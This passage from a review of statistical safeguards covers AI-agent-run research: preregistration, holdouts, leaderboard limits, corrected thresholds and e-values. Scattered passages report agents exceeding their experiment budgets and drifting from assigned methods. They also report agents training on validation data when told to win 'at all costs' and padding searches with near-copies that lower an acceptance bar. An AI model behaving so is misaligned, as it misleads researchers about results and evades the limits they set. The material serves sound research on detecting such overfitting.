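Researchers also study AI agents as subjects, for example by having them negotiate or play economic games. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) uses a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, to show how much freedom researchers have in these experiments. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts, questions and rules for outliers. A researcher could report consistent anchoring in three models and leave out the combinations that showed the opposite.

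Vaccaro proposes a registration form that fixes these choices in advance. Researchers must state the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the limits on retries and how they will treat refusals. If another model grades the answers, they must also give its version and prompt. Researchers who plan to check several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report every result. Adaptive designs are allowed if the rule for adapting is registered first, such as a rule to switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

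On the form, researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried before registering, and whether those results shaped the hypothesis. This is directly relevant to the problem of private runs, but it relies on honest answers, as Vaccaro concedes. When agents run the experiments, a harness could fill in this part from a complete record of the attempts.

The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning take the opposite view of cheap experiments. In a passage Vaccaro quotes, they write that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, since cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Another objection is that anyone can rerun a cheap experiment if the code is public, but rerunning that code repeats only the version that worked, not the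 ones the researcher abandoned. Vaccaro is more convincing on both points, though the paper doesn't test whether researchers who use the form produce more reliable results.

### What commitment changed in human research

The evidence that committing in advance changes results comes mainly from medicine, psychology and economics. Almost all of it is observational, because nobody randomly assigned studies to be registered or not.

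In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. The drop came as registration on ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, became standard. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so many more might have looked successful if the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results.

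The later trials were registered and the earlier ones were not, so changes over time are a bigger concern here than self-selection. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved greatly over those decades, leaving less for a new drug to add. Researchers may also have tested the most promising drugs first, and trial methods became stricter in other ways. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor the use of placebos explained the drop, but they could not separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000. Registration probably accounts for some of the 49-point fall, but the data can't show how much.

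In a registered report, the authors commit to a plan and the journal agrees to publish the results, both before the data exist. Reviewers can ask for changes to the plan at that stage, and in a second review they check that the authors followed it and that their conclusions match the data. A null result doesn't prevent publication, so the authors have less reason to avoid one.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports with the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% figure is hard to believe as a record of everything psychologists test, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them.

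The 52-point gap reflects publication bias as well as p-hacking, because many ordinary studies with null results never reach a journal and registered reports remove that filter too. Authors may also choose the format for ideas they doubt. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt the original finding. But only half the hypotheses in the other 30 found support, so replications explain only a small part of the gap. Careful or sceptical researchers may also be more willing to use the format. The comparison is good evidence that ordinary papers overstate how often hypotheses succeed, but it can't show which feature of registered reports makes the difference.

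Registration is less effective when nobody compares the paper with the plan. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. According to its 2019 report, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of its registered primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

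Some of these discrepancies may be innocent. Authors sometimes save an outcome for a later paper, or change the protocol for good reasons before seeing any data and forget to update the registry. COMPare also had no comparison group, because outcome switching is usually invisible in a trial with no registered plan. Its results therefore show that registration made switching detectable and that a great deal of it remained, but not whether registration reduced it.

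The plan's level of detail also seems to matter. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments published in 15 economics journals between 2018 and 2021. When researchers p-hack, or journals reject null results, an unusually large number of published results fall just past the threshold for significance. Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference in this pattern between registered and unregistered experiments, but experiments with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. A short registry entry can name an experiment but leave its outcomes and analysis open, so it commits the author to little.

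Self-selection is a serious problem here, while changes over time are a minor one because the sample covers only four years. Economists chose whether to write a detailed plan, and those who did may have been more careful anyway or had the money for larger experiments. Editors may also be more willing to publish a null result that comes with a full plan, which would produce the same pattern even if the plans changed no one's analysis. Still, the finding fits the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, where Claude Code went beyond its own loose plan in every run.

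## Limiting what the search learns from the test data

Freezing a threshold does little good if the agent has already fitted its recipe to the examples that decide the test. Suppose the new learning-rate schedule must beat the old one by 0.29 points over 10 seeds, but the deciding test uses the validation set that guided the search. If chance in the choice of examples shifts the measured difference between two recipes with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 100 useless changes will look about half a point better than the baseline, even with fresh seeds, and will probably pass without any change to the plan.

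The remedy is to keep some data away from the search altogether and to limit what the agent learns from the rest. Statisticians work out how much protection a limit gives by counting the different models that the feedback could lead to.

### Why adaptive choices are different

Suppose a test set contains $n$ examples drawn at random from a large population. If a researcher picks one model without looking at the test set, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a ceiling of $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ on the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$. For $k$ models picked in this way, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large:

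$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

With 4,000 examples, the margin of error is 2.1 points when testing one model and 3.6 points when testing a thousand. Testing many models therefore widens the margin only a little, as long as the researcher could have written down the whole list before seeing any scores.

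*The Ladder*, by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, describes an attack that escapes this bound with a single adaptive choice. In a contest with 4,000 scored yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits 1,000 random lists of answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. On average, a kept list is right on about 50.6% of the scored questions, and the vote combines these slight advantages. The final submission should score about 61%, although its accuracy on any other questions is still 50%.

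The bound holds for the thousand random lists because the attacker could have named them all in advance. But the final submission depends on which of them scored above 50%, so there are up to $2^{1000}$ possible submissions. A bound that covers all of these allows an error of about 30 points. In general, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with only $\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$ for models fixed in advance.

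### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm makes this attack much harder by publishing a new score only when it beats the old one by more than a margin $\eta$, which the organiser chooses.

1. The first submission sets the best published error rate.
2. For each later submission, the algorithm computes the error rate on the test set.
3. If that rate is lower than the published best by more than $\eta$, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
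4. Otherwise, the competitor sees the old best again.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the best published error rate is 20%. Two competitors whose models have error rates of 19.4% and 45% will both see 20%. Neither learns anything about small differences, which are the most likely to be due to luck.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, and each update lowers the published one by a minimum amount, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ updates. Listing when they happened and what each one displayed is enough to reconstruct everything the competitors learned. This leaves far fewer possible histories than an ordinary leaderboard does. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the published best probably stays within a constant multiple of

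$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the lowest true error rate among all the submissions so far. An ordinary leaderboard that receives a hundred times as many submissions may need a hundred times as much test data to stay equally accurate under attack. The Ladder needs only slightly more.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 test questions, it ensures only that the best published score is within about 22 points of the true score. The Ladder did much better when Blum and Hardt attacked it. The ordinary leaderboard's score drifted far from the true score, but the Ladder's error was no larger than the best of that many random lists would be expected to gain by luck, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists.

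Choosing the margin in advance can be difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. This version compares the new submission with the best one so far, question by question, and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. When they tried it on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the experiment is evidence that the Ladder does no harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable, but it doesn't show that the Ladder would correct one distorted by overfitting.

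The simplest arrangement gives each team its own Ladder and assumes that nobody has two accounts. Twenty agents that search in parallel and share their notes would break that assumption, so they need a single Ladder between them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) applies a similar idea to data analysis in general. Its reusable holdout is a set of data that analysts can consult only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which computes each requested quantity on both the training data and the holdout. If the results are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added. The permitted number of requests grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the permitted number of overfitted results grows only with its square. The paper also analyses a simpler scheme, in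 which the holdout gives only yes-or-no answers. A series of $k$ answers has at most $2^k$ possible outcomes, so a short series can't reveal much.

### One bit of feedback

AI agents are well suited to testing such limits, because a researcher can erase an agent's memory and control exactly what it sees. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), researchers at Amazon, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus in a search loop on eight tasks for their preprint *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The agent predicted incomes from census records, classified synthetic gene data, judged the sentiment of film reviews and classified two sets of images. It also trained an image generator, a language model and a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

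After each submission, the agent learned only whether the new model had beaten the best validation score so far, not what it scored. Unlike the Ladder, this scheme doesn't require a new model to win by a minimum margin, but it limits the search to 50 submissions and ends it early after seven improvements.

The first submission always counts as an improvement. The model at the $j$-th improvement therefore depends only on which of the other 49 submissions produced the remaining $j-1$ improvements up to that point. The number of possibilities is

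$$N_j = \binom{49}{j-1},$$

which is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven improvements, so that $\delta_j = 0.05/7$. The margin of error is then

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 validation items, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. It only about doubles, even with fourteen million possible models, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. If the search received 50 full scores, each with 5,001 possible values, the margin would be more than 20 points by the same calculation.

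The restriction does not seem to have hurt performance. On all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did at least as well on the holdout as agents that saw full scores, with three runs of each kind. For the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the formula gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The measured differences between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points, and each was within its margin.

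One reason may be that the useful changes had large effects. The agents began with basic code, and Bertran and colleagues suggest that they were often choosing between quite different strategies and needed to know only which was better. In a mature recipe, where most useful changes add a fraction of a point, a single bit would more often reflect luck. The guaranteed margins are also too wide to confirm such small gains. Reducing the margin at the seventh improvement from 4.7 points to half a point would take about 440,000 validation items. One-bit feedback can limit overfitting during the search, but the training example would still need a separate final test to establish a half-point gain.

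Researchers also need to register the limits on the search in advance. If a researcher sets the budget at 50 submissions and seven improvements after looking at the record, the count of possible histories is wrong and the bound no longer holds.

### Passing the recipe through a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues suspect that ordinary searches overfit so little because successful recipes are simple. A recipe that another expert can follow from one line of notes has little room for details that suit particular validation examples.

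To test this, they let the agent search with full scores. Each time it found an improvement, a second agent condensed the recipe into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent then rebuilt the model from the prompt and the training data, without seeing any validation data or the original code. For the film reviews, one longer prompt of 64 tokens just named a standard pretrained model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings.

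The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 improvements. In a more detailed test on the language model, prompts of 16 tokens still worked, but performance dropped sharply at eight tokens, which left no room for the batch size and some other settings.

The 5% criterion is lenient, since a model with 94% accuracy could lose more than four points and still count as reproduced. On the film reviews, agents with a blank prompt averaged 91.1% on the holdout, which is within 5% of the 94.3% that the one-bit search reached on its validation set, so the criterion can hardly distinguish a good prompt from a blank one on that task. But blank prompts generally did only about as well as the first model in each search, so on tasks with more room for improvement the prompts evidently contained useful information.

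Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation performance "at all costs" and let them read the validation examples and labels. They also shrank the validation set for some tasks, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The agents had usually trained on the validation data, which no limit on the scores they receive would prevent.

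The short prompt did not reproduce these false gains, even with 128 tokens. The rebuilt model fell more than 5% short in all 38 cases, but in only six of the other 64. Rebuilding a model from a brief description could therefore be a useful check when the original validation data may have leaked into training. The experiment provides less evidence about subtle overfitting, because a genuine recipe whose score includes half a point of luck would easily pass.

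### Benchmarks that reveal several scores

With a single overall score, a search has only one best score to beat. Many benchmarks also publish a score for each task so that users can weight the tasks as they like. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) found that publishing these separate scores can undo much of the Ladder's protection.

Suppose the first model submitted to a benchmark gets 10% of the maths questions wrong and 90% of the law questions. The second gets 40% of each wrong, and the third gets 90% of the maths questions wrong and 10% of the law questions. On a plain average, the third model sets no record, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about it. But it is the best choice for a user who cares only about law, so a leaderboard has to report it to serve that user. More tasks create more ways to be best, and each one gives the search another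 chance to learn about the test data.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test set must be to keep the best score accurate under every possible weighting of the tasks, after $k$ submissions by a developer who may be trying to mislead the leaderboard. If the number of tasks is fixed, the required size grows in proportion to $\log k$, as it does for a single score. Once the number of tasks reaches some multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows as $\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for answering every query in full. It still grows at that rate if the leaderboard publishes only the name of the winner under each weighting. The required size is much smaller if users can compare models on one task at a time but not on mixtures of tasks.

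They also attacked archived results from four language model benchmarks. The attacker chose two models with complementary weaknesses and submitted thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one model or the other. These routers chose at random. The attacker then combined the promising ones by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when a router set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The table gives the 90th percentile of the largest gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

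| Benchmark | Gap with task scores, in points | Gap with one score, in points | False winners with task scores | False winners with one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any of the 250 trials. The single score also did badly, because this version published every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8% with a single score but only to 67% with task scores. Larger margins prevent more false winners but can also hide real progress.

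The attacks used 32,768 submissions, or 2,048 for LiveBench. At five minutes per attempt, Karpathy's loop would need almost four months to make 32,768 attempts, although an agent that only recombines existing models could make them quickly. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. Even so, an agent in a search loop rarely needs per-task scores from the validation set, and it can use the training data to find its weak points instead.

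### A holdout built after the search

Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, uses a simpler safeguard in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026). In March 2026, Shin adapted Karpathy's autoresearch to look for better ways to forecast economic growth. The agent could see the full score after every attempt, but the final test data was not in its workspace until the search was over.

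The protocol keeps autoresearch's division between written instructions, one editable script and an immutable evaluator. Here the script produces the forecasts, and the evaluator gives it only data that predates each forecast. The instructions set a budget, and a log records every attempt, including failures and crashes.

The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth into one. The simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. Shin ran three separate searches with Claude Code, scored on 65 quarters from late 2000 to the end of 2016. Each search had a budget of about 200 experiments, but they ran 232, 228 and 201. The controlling program checked the count only before starting a new session, so a session already under way could exceed the budget. The bound of Bertran and colleagues requires a strict limit, so it would not hold with such overruns.

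After the searches, Shin added the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 and scored the chosen methods on them. The table gives each method's typical error (the root mean squared error) divided by that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Method | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
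| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best earlier method on the search data | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

The second search appeared to cut the error by 49%, but the reduction on the holdout was 19%. The third appeared to cut it by 19%, but on the holdout the error rose by 9%. Anyone who picked a method by its search score would have chosen the second, which was also the best on the holdout, but would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

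Even the surviving gains are uncertain, because the one-sided p-values for the first two searches on the holdout were 0.18 and 0.13. Shin notes that 36 quarters give such tests little power. The protocol specifies when to score the holdout but sets no threshold for failure. A registered rule would probably have classed both results as inconclusive.

Shin had told the agent to tune one existing method and not to combine it with others. The log shows that in all three searches, the agent drifted towards new methods as the easy gains ran out. The evaluator could block access to future data but could not enforce an instruction written in ordinary language.

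Even if a holdout is kept out of the workspace, the model may have memorised it during training. The training data for the language model in Shin's experiment may have covered the economy of 2017 to 2025. Bertran and colleagues face the same problem with their public datasets. They argue that memorisation is less likely because their agents improved gradually instead of starting with the best model, but they accept that only data collected after the model's training would settle the question. Agents can also download data, so Shin recommends disabling internet access and restricting file permissions during the search.

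### An order of access

For the training example, these results suggest letting the agent use the training data freely. The agent could also set part of that data aside for its own checks, examine individual mistakes and compare results by class, because none of this uses up the data needed to test the claim.

The validation set should be on a separate system that returns only an overall verdict. The researcher registers the number of submissions, the maximum number of improvements and, preferably, a margin that an improvement must exceed. Agents that share their findings also share this budget. When it runs out, the search ends, and the researcher freezes the recipe with the best validation score. If there are several finalists, the researcher has to choose between them using the validation set, because choosing by the holdout would turn the holdout into another validation set.

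The researcher then trains the old and new recipes with 10 fresh seeds each, scores them once on the holdout and applies the registered thresholds. The holdout must be large enough to detect the claimed gain. If two models disagree on 5% of examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.7 points with 1,000 examples and 0.16 points with 20,000. A holdout of 1,000 could not reliably detect a half-point gain between those two models, and training more models with other seeds would not change that.

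If the new schedule fails and the researcher sends the agent back to try again, the failure gives the agent feedback from the holdout. One pass-or-fail result reveals little, but five results can form up to 32 different sequences. Fresh test data can replace a used holdout, but getting it may mean waiting for the next quarter's economic figures or having someone collect and label new images. The researcher should therefore decide before the search how many final tests the available data can support.

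## Correcting for the number of attempts

A final test on a holdout needs no correction for the size of the search, because the search didn't use that data. But fresh data isn't always available. Someone testing trading rules has only one market history, and repeating a large survey is expensive. The researcher then has to judge the winner on the same data used to select it, and a threshold suited to a single test is too low. In the training example, the best of 100 useless changes gains about one point on average.

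Researchers can use a formula to raise the threshold, repeat the search on data with no signal, multiply the evidence from successive tests, or rerun the agent to measure how much the results influenced its choice.

### An expected-maximum bar

The simplest correction sets the bar at the best score that luck alone would produce on average. If $N$ is the number of trials and $V$ is the variance of their scores, the bar is

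$$B = \sqrt{V}\,K(N), \qquad K(N) \approx 0.423\,z\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.577\,z\!\left(\frac{0.368}{N}\right).$$

$z(q)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $q$ of the area to its right. $K(N)$ approximates the average value of the largest of $N$ draws from that curve, in standard deviations. Bailey and López de Prado published the formula in 2014 as part of a correction to the Sharpe ratio, a financial measure that divides a strategy's average return by the standard deviation of its returns.

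In the training example, the score is the gain over the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. $K$ is 2.53 for 100 attempts and 3.26 for 1,000, so the bar rises from about 1.0 point to 1.3.

The bar is easy to calculate if the trial ledger is complete. The calculation assumes that the scores of useless changes are independent and normally distributed around zero gain, and that all of the spread in scores is due to luck. Changes that really help or harm widen the spread and make the bar higher than it needs to be.

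The bar can also be too lenient. It is set at the average best score that useless changes would reach, so the best of 100 independent useless changes will still exceed it about 43% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the bar would have to be about 1.3 points for 100 attempts and 1.55 for 1,000.

### How a search can lower its own bar

Researchers normally apply this correction after the search. Gençay (2026) instead applied it during the search in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, a single-author preprint on trading strategies. After each trial, a program recalculates the bar from the ledger. It accepts a new strategy only if the strategy beats both the best one so far and the current bar. At the end, the program checks the accepted strategy against the final bar and reports "no certifiable discovery" if the strategy fails.

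The agent's own trials now determine the bar, and mediocre trials can lower it. Suppose that the ledger contains $N$ trials and the agent adds one whose score equals their mean. The sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the variance formula now divides it by $N$ instead of $N-1$. The standard deviation is therefore multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{2N}.$$

$K(N)$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so one more trial raises it by a fraction of about $1/(2N\ln N)$. The net change in the bar is

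$$\frac{\Delta B}{B} \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\ln N}\right),$$

which is about −0.4% when $N$ is 100. One such trial hardly matters, but 30 of them would lower the bar in the training example from 1.01 points to 0.92. A change that had gained 0.95 points would then pass without being any better than before.

By the same approximation, any trial that scores within about 0.9 standard deviations of the mean lowers the bar when $N$ is 100. In an ordinary search, occasional extreme scores raise it again, but an agent that keeps submitting near-copies of a mediocre strategy produces no extreme scores.

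Gençay calls the effect variance dilution and proposes two defences. One is a variance floor, a minimum value for $V$ that the researcher registers in advance. Gençay chose 0.12 from earlier searches. With this floor, the threshold after 100 trials is a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.88.

The other defence is a bar that can rise but never fall. This removes the benefit of dilution but leaves a mild incentive to avoid bold experiments. Once the program has accepted a strategy, an extreme result from a later experiment could raise the bar enough to disqualify that strategy at the final check, whereas filler could not.

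Gençay advises against counting near-copies as a single trial during the search, because many copies would then reduce both $N$ and the variance, and the bar would fall faster.

To test the defences, Gençay replayed 12 recorded search histories and, at trial 30 of each, inserted 30 near-copies with roughly average scores. The unprotected bar fell in every case, by a median of 0.18 in Sharpe ratio. The variance floor reduced the median fall to 0.05, and the bar that never falls did not change. After the insertions, a new strategy passed the unprotected bar in four of the 12 histories, compared with one for each defence.

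It is less clear whether agents would exploit this unprompted. With an unprotected bar, the median share of near-copies was 69% when the model guiding the search could see the bar and 65% when it saw only the raw scores. With a visible bar that could not fall, the share was 64%. Each figure comes from only three searches, so the differences may be noise.

### What the gate refused

Gençay fixed the main protocol in a commit and then ran 53 searches with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, most of them covering about 100 strategies. Most searches used data on 453 US stocks, searching on 2017 to 2021 and reserving 2022 to 2025 for the final evaluation. Others used 39 exchange-traded funds or added information from company accounts.

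Of the 37 searches that had to clear the bar (the gated searches), 36 reported no certifiable discovery. All 16 ungated searches reported a strategy. Gençay measured how each search's chosen strategy performed on the later data, including the strategies that had not cleared the bar. In every search, gated or not, the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio included zero. The one certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

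The gate therefore stopped the agents from announcing strategies that the later data didn't confirm, but it didn't help them find better ones. The study also can't show whether the gate recognises a good strategy, since a program that always reported "no certifiable discovery" would have done so 37 times out of 37. Gençay takes the single certification, in the search with the strongest early record, as a sign that the gate can tell good strategies from bad ones, but one unconfirmed case is weak evidence for that.

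A better test would include some strategies with a known advantage, to see how many the gate rejects. Gençay acknowledges that the study had none. The gate could reject many such strategies. Over five years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.45, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would exceed a threshold of 0.88 only about a fifth of the time. The later data also cannot show that the rejected strategies were worthless, because the confidence intervals typically extended about 0.9 in each direction.

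The trials were probably far from independent, which would explain why only one of 37 searches produced a certification when luck should clear the bar 43% of the time. By one of Gençay's measures, 100 strategies amounted to only six to eight independent ones. The best of seven independent draws would clear a bar meant for 100 by luck only about 4% of the time. A search with more varied strategies might pass by luck much more often, and Gençay doesn't claim a formal error rate for the bar.

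The bar did make it possible to stop early. Gençay tried a rule that ended the search once the bar had matched or exceeded the best score for three trials in a row. These searches stopped after eight or nine trials and cost about \$0.10 each instead of \$1.80. Their strategies did no worse on the later data, though the intervals are too wide to be sure. However, the rule would abandon a search whose first good idea came on the twentieth attempt.

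### Searches on shuffled data

A researcher who doubts the formula's assumptions can measure what luck produces by running the same search on data that contain no signal. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *EVOQUANTLAB*, describe this check for a system that evolves formulas to predict asset returns. The system records the best score from the real search, then runs a number of null searches, each with the same number of trials, on data whose blocks it has shuffled. Shuffling whole blocks is meant to break the link between the formulas and later returns while keeping the short-run patterns within each block. If there are $B_0$ null searches, the p-value is

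$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null searches whose best score equals or beats the real one}}{B_0 + 1}.$$

With 19 null searches, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and the real search has to beat all 19 to reach it. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 null searches.

This method doesn't need the scores to follow a bell curve, and it allows for near-copies because the null searches produce them too. But it assumes that shuffling removes the signal without changing the noise, and that the agent searches shuffled data the same way it searches real data. A language model may notice that something is wrong with the shuffled data and change its approach. Yang and colleagues' system is less exposed to this problem because a conventional algorithm does most of the searching, by combining and mutating formulas.

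Yang and colleagues use the p-value to diagnose the search. If it is high enough that the best score could be luck, the system reviews the range of formulas and the number of trials before the next round. Their main text doesn't report these p-values or the number of null searches, so it offers no direct evidence that the check works.

On later data, the system's best-looking formula from development had an average information ratio (a relative of the Sharpe ratio) of 2.5, compared with 0.96 for the best rival system. But the test periods lasted only 10 to 15 weeks, so the annual ratio has a standard error of about two in each market. The comparison also covered the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the null searches contributed.

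Shuffling the labels would work badly in the training example. Accuracy would drop to chance, where the variation between seeds may be quite different. A better null search would retrain the unchanged recipe 100 times with new seeds and keep the best score. Nineteen of these searches would take 1,900 runs. They would reproduce the effect of lucky seeds, but not the gains that a changed recipe can make by fitting particular validation examples.

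### Evidence that can be multiplied

Researchers often want to run a few seeds, look at the result and run more if it is promising. With ordinary p-values, every extra look adds another chance of a false positive, a problem that e-values avoid.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis of no real effect is true. It is like the payout from a \$1 bet on which a gambler can't expect to profit under that hypothesis. If the gambler puts the whole payout into the next bet, the e-values multiply. Three successive tests with e-values of 4, 2.5 and 2 turn \$1 into \$20.

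A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, since a higher chance would by itself push the average above 1. A product of 20 is therefore enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. This holds even if the researcher checks after every test and stops as soon as the product reaches 20.

In the training example, suppose that the search is over and the researcher tests one frozen schedule in batches of five fresh seeds per recipe. A suitable e-value compares how likely the observed gain $\hat{d}$ would be if the true gain were $\delta = 0.5$ points with how likely it would be if the true gain were zero:

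$$\text{e-value} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\hat{d} - \delta^2/2}{\text{SE}^2}\right).$$

The standard error of each batch is 0.25 points, so gains of 0.43, 0.37 and 0.34 give e-values of about 4, 2.5 and 2. The researcher can stop after the third batch and conclude that the schedule helps. The average gain over the 15 seeds is 0.38 points, which is only just enough. A single test with 15 seeds fixed in advance would have required 0.24 points. The requirement is higher here because the researcher can stop at any time.

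Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built e-values into POPPER, a system of AI agents that tests scientific claims. One claim was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. One agent designs a test of a measurable consequence, and another writes and runs the code, which returns a p-value. POPPER then converts this to an e-value with the formula

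$$\text{e-value} = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The published example matches $\kappa = 0.5$, for which the e-value is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$.

For ZAP70, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the running product to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047, for a final product of 30.78. POPPER accepted the claim because the product exceeded 10, its threshold for a 10% error rate. Converting p-values this way makes individual tests much less powerful, since a single test needs a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20.

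POPPER has a success threshold but no falsification threshold. It tries to refute the null hypothesis, so a product below 10 leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't count against it.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by permuting the columns of real datasets to remove any effect. Their agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table compares POPPER with Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values that assumes the tests are independent, and with a version of POPPER that doesn't check whether each test is relevant to the claim.

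| Claims tested | POPPER's power | POPPER's false positives | Fisher's method, false positives | No relevance check, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings from six fields | 64% | 10.3% | 31.1% | 13.4% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 58% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 34.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 59% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 30.0% |

POPPER's error rates were close to the intended 10%, but this depended heavily on the agents' competence. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 claims was 78%. E-values can't correct for a wrong p-value or for a test that has little to do with the claim. Huang and colleagues analysed POPPER's failures and found that the most common cause was a misinterpreted p-value, which accounted for 36% of them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

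The guarantee also requires the agent to choose each test without knowing how the data will turn out. POPPER's design agent receives only descriptions of the datasets, but the underlying language model may have been trained on the data itself. Huang and colleagues warn that this could cause severe p-hacking and recommend datasets unlikely to be in the training data. They also note that ignoring failed tests can invalidate the product if a test's failure is related to the result it would have given.

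A search loop that scores every recipe on the same validation set breaks this requirement, because each new recipe depends on the earlier scores. Even with fresh data for every test, a researcher who tracked a separate product of e-values for each of 100 schedules couldn't use 20 as the threshold for the best one. Each useless schedule has up to a 5% chance of reaching 20, so the threshold for the best of 100 would have to be 2,000. E-values protect well against repeated looks at one claim, but searching among many claims still requires a higher threshold.

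### Replaying the agent

An AI agent, unlike a human analyst, can repeat an analysis without remembering the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this in a four-step method that estimates how much the result influenced the agent's choice of analysis and adjusts the p-value accordingly.

1. Save the agent's final code and its p-value, $u$.
2. Draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each one.
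3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is $u$ or lower, and an unfavourable group.
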